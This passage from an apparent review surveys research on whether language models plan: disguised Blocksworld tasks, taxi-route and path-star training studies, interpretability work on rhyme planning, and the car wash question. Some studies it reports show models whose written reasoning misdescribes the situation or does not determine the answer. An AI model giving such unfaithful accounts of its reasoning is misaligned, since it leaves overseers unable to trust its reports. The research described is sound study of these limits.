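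DeepSeek-R1 could often identify what the misleading names stood for when asked. In a simple navigation task, it recovered most of the meanings, whether or not the names had made it fail, and then planned well from its own translation. It was less successful in Blocksworld but still recovered most of the meanings. GPT-4 had solved few disguised tasks even when given the translation. DeepSeek-R1 seems able to translate the names and to plan, but seems to have trouble doing both at the same time.

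Feedback also helped DeepSeek-R1, which solved 76 percent of the Blocksworld tasks with misleading names when it had up to three rounds and a checker pointed out its errors between them. The same procedure raised o4-mini's score only from 40 to 44 percent.

### What the extra reasoning may be for

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The model may have had to work through rules that it could have guessed from ordinary names. It may also have used the extra tokens to translate the names back into familiar ones, or just to write them, because a random string usually takes more tokens than a word.

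The tokens needed to write the new names probably don't fully explain the longer output. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, DeepSeek-R1's average output on Blocksworld grew by about 80 percent even when the new names were ordinary English words, which take few tokens each. This makes the longer output better evidence that the model is doing extra work, though it doesn't show whether that work is translation or planning.

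A token limit can also make a model appear less able than it is. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen3-32B proposes and repairs plans. Misleading names lengthened the model's reasoning so much that the system needed a higher token limit to do well. Some of the tasks Gemini lost may have needed more tokens than it had.

### Finding the shortest plan

A valid plan can be wasteful, and the waste can reveal the method. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were *optimal*, meaning as short as possible. In most of their tasks, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that the goal mentions, and the bottom block of the goal tower stays where it is. The shortest plan then has

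2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions, because moving a block takes two. One task has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. Moving every block to the table first would take 90 actions in all. Gemini found a plan with 22, so it did not use that strategy here.

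The researchers also rewrote the tasks as puzzles about a graph, a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows. The table becomes a root node, the hand becomes a transfer node that can hold one other node, and each tower becomes a chain of arrows leading away from the root. A clear block becomes a leaf, a node with no arrow leading out of it, and unstacking a block becomes detaching a leaf from its parent.

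| Type of task | Tasks | Valid plans, blocks | Valid plans, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block in ever taller towers | 48 | 13 | 14 |
| Ever more towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks all increasing | 33 | 16 | 14 |

Gemini did about equally well on both versions. Of its valid plans, 38 out of 43 were optimal in the block version and 33 out of 41 in the graph version. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine reasoning about structure, since the graph version removes hints about physical blocks. But "root", "leaf" and "detach" are familiar to anyone who has programmed with tree-shaped data. The test shows that Gemini doesn't need the problem described as blocks on a table, but success with random strings would be stronger evidence that it can do without meaningful names.

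The block and graph versions of the hardest type of task often gave different results. Gemini solved eight tasks in both versions, eight only as blocks and six only as graphs. The researchers suggest that the two versions may require partly different reasoning, but occasional random errors would produce the same pattern. Repeating each version several times would help to distinguish between these explanations.

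Many of the failures look like slips. In the graph version of the hardest tasks, 12 of the 19 invalid plans had exactly the optimal number of actions. One wrong action makes a plan of 500 steps invalid, so rare slips would produce complete failures among otherwise perfect plans. Bohnet and colleagues describe the change from perfect plans to complete failure as a sign of a strict limit on memory or simulation. It is also hard to tell these two explanations apart when puzzles grow in size.

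The comparison with classical planners is also less impressive than it looks. The planners solved few of these tasks, but they had only 60 seconds for each, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The tasks are also easy for anyone who knows to uncover each goal block and then stack these blocks in order, which gives an optimal plan without searching through many alternatives.

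When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that this procedure no longer gave the shortest plan, Gemini still found valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks. Only five of those plans were optimal, and most of the others were about 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. This suggests that Gemini used an efficient procedure for the simpler arrangement and a less efficient one when the goal blocks got in each other's way.

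Bohnet and colleagues propose two explanations for Gemini's success. The first is that the model simulates an algorithm in its written reasoning, listing the blocks above each goal block and removing them one at a time. The summaries of its reasoning contain such lists. Gemini also used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, regardless of the plan's length. A search through many plans would probably have used more tokens per step as the tasks grew. But the model could also have used tokens at a steady rate by drafting the plan a few times before answering, so the rate doesn't show that it tracked the full state.

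The second explanation is a *geometric memory*, in which the model's activations place connected blocks close together so it can find its way through a tower without rereading the whole list of facts. Bohnet and colleagues suggest this because Gemini finds the right facts efficiently even though the prompt lists them in random order. But a transformer's attention can already look up a matching fact anywhere in the prompt, so efficient lookup doesn't require a spatial map. The researchers consider the first explanation strongly supported and leave the second open. Testing it would require access to Gemini's activations. Researchers have had such access to smaller planners trained on Blocksworld, whose activations they have probed.

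## Route finding in city streets and star-shaped graphs

Gemini learned from so much text that nobody can say which patterns in it shaped the model's plans. Researchers who train a small model on a single kind of route control every training example, so they can see what it learns from correct answers alone.

### Taxi directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The models never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes (computed with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic), and a third from random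 walks through the city.

Given new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly 100 percent of the models' next turns were legal. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 91 percent of the time.

But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

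Their own tests check longer continuations. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, they have the same options from there. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both routes. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1 percent. The *distinction* test compares routes that lead to different situations, using continuations that are legal in only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts where they are legal and rejects where they are not. The inductive bias probe later applied the same idea to newly learned tasks.

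| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores are hard to interpret, because a model trained on shortest routes should give a legal but roundabout continuation a tiny probability even if it represents the map accurately. The compression scores are better evidence, since the shortest route from an intersection to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got to that intersection.

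Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route couldn't be drawn without it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To check whether occasional random errors could cause this, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model probably had inconsistent information about where streets lead and didn't just write a wrong direction now and then.

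### Forcing the taxi off its route

As a practical test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal turns from which the taxi could still reach its destination. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
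| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

If the test routes were about as long as the training routes, the drop from 99 to 69 percent means that the shortest-route model failed almost every time it was diverted. The training routes average about 40 tokens, and over that length a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn diverts only about a third of the taxis.

The random-walk model had 40 times as much training text as the shortest-route model and 17 times as many parameters. Size alone doesn't explain its success, because the model trained on noisy shortest routes was just as large and did worst. Variety in the training data seems to matter more. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa makes the same point about Othello, where random games include "the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". An Othello model trained on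 random games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Detours also test the taxi models differently. Random walks can go anywhere, so for the model trained on them, a diverted taxi looks much like the training data. The shortest-route model was trained only on taxis following their best routes, so for that model a detour is out-of-distribution. Its failure shows that it could not use whatever it had learned about which streets leave each intersection when it started from an unexpected position, but doesn't show what rule it used instead.

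Some of the random-walk model's weakness came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then completed 85 percent of its routes when there were detours at 75 percent of turns, and its compression score was 0.65. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95 percent and 0.71. But a model trained to predict several turns at once also reached 95 percent, with a compression score of only 0.64, so the compression score does not reliably predict how well a model handles detours.

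### A star with one hard choice

Training a model on correct routes can also hide the one decision that matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the *path-star* task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a graph with a start node at the centre and several arms of equal length. The model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal.

Suppose the start is node 10 and the three arms are

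10 → 4 → 17 → 23

10 → 8 → 2 → 15

10 → 31 → 6 → 9

The prompt lists the nine arrows in random order, followed by the start, 10, and the goal, 15. The answer is 10, 8, 2, 15. Working backwards is an easy way to find it. The arrow into 15 comes from 2, the arrow into 2 comes from 8, and the arrow into 8 comes from 10.

Language models normally learn by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token in a training example from the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written. This path gives the model three problems to solve.

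| Correct path so far | Next node | Arrows leading onward | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 → 4, 10 → 8, 10 → 31 | Trace the arm back from 15 |
| 10, 8 | 2 | 8 → 2 | Copy the node after 8 |
| 10, 8, 2 | 15 | 2 → 15 | Copy the node after 2 |

The model quickly learns to find the path's most recent node in the list of arrows and copy the node that its arrow points to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. It gives the right answer at every step except the first, so only the first step can still teach the model to trace an arm. The model gets no partial credit there, because one wrong lookup usually leads to the wrong first node. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of 10,000 combinations would work, and the training signal would not show which combinations were nearly right.

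### Testing for the cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model trained on 200,000 examples and learned to reproduce them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, around 50 percent of the time with two arms and 20 percent with five. This is an in-distribution failure, because the test graphs differed from the training graphs only in their node numbers and the order of the arrows.

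To expose the cheat, the researchers chose the first node for the model at random. In the example, they might write 10, 4 and let the model continue. Nearly every model then followed the chosen arm to its end almost 100 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Following the arrows isn't a mistake in itself, because each node along an arm has only one way forward. But the models did no better than guessing when they chose the first node themselves, which shows that they had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the right one.

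Changing the training confirmed this. When the models learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch could solve the task, because every step was then a lookup. A second change, *teacherless* training, replaced the correct earlier nodes with blanks so that the model had nothing to copy from. Most models then couldn't even learn the training examples, but some solved the easier graphs. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it would if it were learning to work backwards.

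### Which features of the task cause the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would also cause trouble in harder tasks that require looking ahead, such as writing a story whose backstory must be planned before the opening conflict but told after it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, questioned this by looking for other causes. Models asked for only the first node also failed, although they had nothing to copy. So the cheat at most uses up training signal that could have taught the right method, rather than directly preventing models from learning it.

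Success depended heavily on the order of the prompt. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows together and put the start and goal before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. When he shuffled the arrows individually, every run failed. But the easier order allows a new shortcut. The first node is always a fixed number of places before the goal, so the model can find it by position without following any arrows. A type of transformer that can use text on both sides of each position provided better evidence. With the arrows fully shuffled and extra examples that repeated each graph with a different goal, it succeeded in at least 91 percent of runs. Ordinary language models can use only earlier text, which makes it harder for them to connect arrows that appear in the wrong order.

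In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund got ordinary language models to learn the task with the arrows shuffled and standard next-token training. One change that worked was using any node on the arm as the goal during training. In the example, if the goal is 2 instead of 15, the model needs only one backward lookup to find 8. It can learn this easier problem first and then extend it. Varying the arm lengths, hiding some of the correct earlier nodes, and training on certain branching trees also helped. Several of these changes leave the copying cheat available, so the cheat alone doesn't prevent learning. Models fail on the original task because every example has the same shape and none contains an easier version of the hard step.

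Frydenlund also argues that the difficulty isn't planning. In one experiment, the models had to match the first node of every arm with its last node before writing the path. This requires no choice between arms, yet the models learned the task in only four of 80 runs, so the hard part seems to be tracing a chain of arrows. That is a good reason not to use the star-graph task as a general measure of planning. But the correct first node still depends on a goal several steps away, which is what Bachmann and Nagarajan meant by looking ahead.

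The methods also succeeded only on small graphs, and all of them worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the task as a textbook failure of next-token learning. That is accurate for the original version of the task, which Frydenlund's models also failed to learn, even when every training graph was new.

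### Training methods that look further ahead

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text. In half of the examples, they inserted a later part of the path before the first step, so the model had to predict that part before it predicted which arm to take. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model. With arms of five nodes, ordinary training gave 50 percent accuracy for two arms, 20 percent for five and 5 percent for twenty. Training with the inserted nodes gave 100 percent in all three cases, even when the model wrote the path directly. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy after this training was still 50 percent when the model wrote the path directly, but 91 percent when it first generated a later part of the path itself.

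Their results also include an exception to the original finding. The larger Llama 3.2 3B solved every test with two or five arms of five nodes after ordinary next-token training. It did no better than guessing with twenty arms or with arms of ten nodes, so size or earlier training on general text increased the range of graphs it could solve but did not remove the limit.

Other researchers changed what the model predicts. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer trained to predict two nodes at a time learned to reason backwards from the goal, and that a larger one showed the same pattern of attention. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on star graphs with five arms of five nodes, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved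 them perfectly.

Differences in training data make such comparisons difficult. Teoh and colleagues point out that some earlier successes used only 50 numbers to label nodes and supplied new graphs throughout training. They went back to 100 numbers and a fixed set of 200,000 examples. Their method, which predicts the next internal state, stayed close to 100 percent accuracy even on graphs with seven arms of seven nodes, while the rival methods they tested didn't solve every graph.

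### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Nobody knows what rule the shortest-route taxi model used, because its training data could have supported many. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting a known shortcut into the data. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions step by step, keeping only the last digit of each result. Some other feature of the written steps always matched the answer during training, but the researchers removed that match in the test.

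In one version, the model evaluates an inner expression with value z, raises z to the fourth power and adds a number Y. The researchers set

Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10,

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit, so the answer is always z. If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which becomes 1. Y is 2, and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. The model can therefore copy z from earlier in its working and skip the rest. In the test, Y is a different number, such as 7. The right answer is then 8, but a model that copies z still answers 3.

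The *shortcut rate* is the share of test questions on which the model gives the answer the planted shortcut predicts. Each row of the table is based on 300 ordinary questions and 300 with the shortcut broken.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy with shortcut intact | Accuracy with shortcut broken | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number used in a hidden step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
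| Sum of the first three results inside a sub-problem | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Sum of the last three results inside it | 100% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions where a result is 0 | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

With ten possible digits, a random error would match the shortcut's prediction only about one time in nine, so rates this high suggest that the model used the planted rule. The rate is less informative in the last row, where the answer is yes or no and the shortcut always predicts the wrong one. Every error there counts as following the shortcut, so the rate is 100 percent minus the accuracy. Still, the accuracy of 9.7 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the fourth row, about a fifth of the answers were neither right nor what the shortcut predicts, so the model may have learned only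 a rough version of the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues also trained a second kind of model that sees only the sub-problem it is working on, which hides the shortcut. Its accuracy stayed between 86 and 99.7 percent when the researchers broke the shortcut, so a network of the same design could learn the intended calculation from the same expressions. However, this model could also learn the shortcut in a version where it could work out the hidden number from what it saw, so the result doesn't show that it resists shortcuts in general.

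The planted shortcuts always gave the right answer during training, so the experiment can't show how often models learn the less reliable shortcuts found in ordinary text. It does show that a model can write out its working and still take its answer from an irrelevant part of that working.

### What carries over to general language models

Researchers trained all of the taxi, path-star and expression models specifically for these experiments, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a pretrained model on one task. The failures show that training on correct answers can leave a shortcut in place, but they don't show that a general language model uses the same shortcut. General text contains chains of many lengths, along with wrong turns and corrections, so it resembles the random walks and the mixed path-star examples more than the narrow data that caused the failures.

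Vafa and colleagues tested eight general models, without extra training, on puzzles about seating three people. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating plans possible should allow the same further clues, and the compression score measures how often a model follows this rule. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was only 0.21, and no model scored above 0.53. General models can therefore be inconsistent in a similar way, though all eight date from 2024 or earlier.

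Reasoning models can also write the arm backwards from the goal before they answer, which the path-star networks could not do. This turns the task into the reversed version that even small networks learned. Gemini 3 Pro solved some of Bohnet and colleagues' graph puzzles, which have a similar shape.

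## Looking for a plan inside the model

A network that solves a star graph has to choose its first node based on a goal several steps away. Writing a rhyming line is similar, because the line has to lead up to a word with the right sound. Language models can write rhyming couplets without writing out intermediate steps, so researchers have used couplets to look for *latent planning*, which happens in a model's activations rather than its text. A model can also produce the same couplet by improvising, which means writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

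### A rabbit before the line begins

In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features that each respond to something recognisable, as they had when tracing how it does addition. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

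When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Suppressing the feature worked only at the line break. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method misses some plans.

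Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then pushed the model's activations in the corresponding direction. The model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which no longer rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

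### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something a plan only if it has two effects. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". Removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would still write "is", so this is forward planning without backward planning.

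Reading a future word from the activations is weaker evidence of planning than either effect. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict several of the next numbers, even though the model only has to keep adding two.

### A test that found improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a test for planning that works on any prompt. For each token the model writes, they find a set of features that accounts for most of the choice. They keep the features that promote some later token, then suppress them and let the model continue. The features count as a plan only if the next token changes, something between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears. The researchers exclude later tokens that already appear in the prompt and cases where the edit reduces the output to nonsense.

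Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model seems to have improvised a good rhyme, but the test checks for a particular word, so it could miss a plan that specified only a sound.

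The researchers also tested the model on 60 short Python tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features that promoted the "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket and left the rule out.

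Another example is less convincing. The model had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced its plan to write the "2" back to a feature at the word "find", which apparently comes from the opening instruction to write a function to find the number. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" can't depend on which number the prompt names afterward. Suppressing the feature did make the model stop using the formula, but the feature can't have been a plan for that formula, because nothing in the prompt had called for it yet. The test can therefore misclassify a useful early feature as a plan.

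Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones, which may just be harder. It sometimes had features for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it also promoted a minus sign, and suppressing that produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

### Does planning grow with size?

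Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model needs the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The largest model chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

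In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers multiplied such features by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The smaller models sometimes got the earlier word wrong even when they could find the answer. In a similar task about counting, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

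The Qwen3 models showed much less planning in couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. The larger models did show forward planning. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet, these models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after a line written for the new rhyme than after the original line, so the earlier words did little to prepare for it. The models seem to retrieve the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, certain features make the model attend back to the end of the first line.

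Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, based on tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They found evidence of planning in all of them. They changed the rhyme by steering the activations at the end of the first line. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word without steering. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

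The two studies probably disagree because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen's models still had access to the first line while being pushed towards a rhyme. These two strong influences may have hidden a weaker one from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both strong influences, so their test could detect a slight preference.

Such a preference may also arise only in the last few words of a line. One of the steered lines ends in "sun and rain", and a model that selects "rain" just before writing "sun and" has planned only two words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found similar short plans in a minority of couplets, such as features for "night" that were active before the model wrote "in the night". These models therefore seem to plan a few words ahead fairly often, but there is little evidence that most of them plan a whole line.

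### Where the rhyme is stored

Another weakness of steering at the last word of the first line is that this word sets the rhyme. Changing its activations is a little like changing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model improvised. The line break has no sound of its own, so if editing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied or computed something at that position before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

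Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words just after it. They then replaced the activations at one position, in every layer, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme.

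| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

All three of the largest models encoded the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B used it there. The others continued to rely on the first line. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the last word of the first line mattered most in the early layers. From around layer 30, the line break mattered more, and its effect peaked at 63 percent in layer 33. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break reproduced 90 percent of that peak, while random sets of heads had no effect. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the peak has a wide range of 48 to 78 percent, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the contrast with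 the other models.

Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme and did not test whether the preceding words prepared for it. A model that keeps looking back at the first line could still choose words that prepare for the rhyme.

### Legal moves that don't reach the goal

A Blocksworld plan is a sequence of actions rather than a single rhyming word. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld plans with three to five blocks. One group of copies learned from a classical planner's plans, which the researchers call optimal. A second group learned from random sequences of legal actions, with the final state as the goal, and a third from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state.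 On new tasks of the same size, each group reached the goal at least 97 percent of the time on average.

The researchers stopped each plan partway, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the action was legal. From the middle layers onwards, the probes were almost perfect (F1 near 1). Other probes, trained to predict the state of the blocks, were perfect at detecting whether the hand was empty but poor at detecting which block was on which. This is a serious gap because the goal specifies which block should be on which.

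The copies' own probabilities gave a different result. The researchers checked how often a copy gave every legal next action a higher average log-probability than every illegal one. They also tested the copies on tasks with six to ten blocks.

| Training plans | Legal actions all ranked first (3–5 blocks) | Goal reached, 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
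| Random | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Optimal | 9% | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |

The probes for legal actions still worked well on the larger tasks, even in the copies trained on random plans. Those copies never reached the goal, although between 51 and 72 percent of their plans contained only legal actions. Identifying the legal actions isn't enough to choose one that brings the goal closer.

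The ranking of actions was no better a guide to planning ability, since the copies with the best ranking planned worst. Training on optimal plans doesn't teach a model to assign probability to legal actions that don't help, much as training on shortest routes didn't teach the taxi model to accept detours.

Plan length may explain some of the failure. The random training plans had at most five actions, and many tasks with six or more blocks need longer plans. Results also varied widely between training runs, so the small advantage of optimal plans over random plans without repeated states is not reliable.

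Emami and colleagues did not test whether the copies used the information that the probes found. They could do so by editing the activations to represent a clear block as covered, then checking whether a copy stops trying to pick it up. If it did, that would show only that the copy uses the information to avoid illegal actions. To show planning, they would have to find that editing a later part of the plan changes the actions that lead up to it, as replacing "rabbit" changed the words before it.

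### Plans that a model writes down

Reasoning models can work out a long plan in writing, and they may be unable to do so without writing. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested whether models could find paths through graphs without writing any intermediate steps. Tiny transformers learned to plan up to three steps ahead, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well probes could predict upcoming tokens in models' written reasoning. Except in tasks with a regular pattern, the right token was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Newer models may plan further ahead, but a Blocksworld plan with dozens of actions is well beyond these limits.

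A written plan isn't necessarily the reason for the move that follows it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from what appears to be noughts and crosses. The model wrote that its move would force a win, and the move was optimal. But the model also misdescribed the board, and under the usual rules its position was already lost. The opponent could win on either of the two empty squares, so both moves were optimal. In another example, the model wrote that there was one empty square when there were six, and still chose an optimal move.

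Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) came closest to a causal test on a reasoning model in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They studied Alibaba's QwQ-32B on Mystery Blocksworld, where it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens per solved task. Its activations for the disguised actions changed as it wrote. After about 7,000 tokens, those for "pick up" under one disguise had come to resemble those for "pick up" under others.

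The researchers then inserted these later activations near the start of new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points with some disguises, and by less on average. In the early layers, random vectors helped too, perhaps because they weakened the misleading meanings of the words. In the later layers, the model's own refined activations worked better than random vectors, and averaging those activations across several disguises worked best. This is evidence that the model uses what it has worked out about the actions, but not that it has chosen a sequence of them. The model also stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers replaced all the actions' activations in part of the text with a single vector, so it may have recovered the meanings from elsewhere.

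A test for planning would need to distinguish a choice stored in the activations from one that the model rereads in its own text. Suppose the goal is two separate towers, which the model can build in either order. Researchers could edit the model's written reasoning to choose the other tower first, and check whether its actions change to match. They could then keep the original text and replace the activations at a token that names neither tower, such as the line break before the answer, with those from a run that built the other tower first.

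If this second edit reverses the order, the model had stored its choice at the line break, as Gemma 3 27B did with the rhyme. If only the rewritten text reverses it, the model is probably using the written plan as it answers, much as Qwen3 and Llama look back at the first line of a couplet. If neither edit has an effect, the written plan probably didn't determine the order. A program could check that the new plans are still valid, and random edits of the same size would test whether any disturbance has the same effect. The experiment needs a model with open weights and a complete record of its reasoning, so outside researchers could not run it on Gemini.

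## The car wash question and constraints left unsaid

A Blocksworld prompt lists the preconditions of every action, however strange their names. Everyday requests leave out most preconditions because the person asking assumes they are obvious. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

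The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A few days later, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same question and options, 71.5 percent chose driving, though some of the others may have clicked without reading carefully.

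The wrong answers mostly explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. This looks like a shortcut, since "walk if it's near" works for most errands but fails when you have to bring the car. But some of the right answers gave reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten more tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

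### Changing the distance

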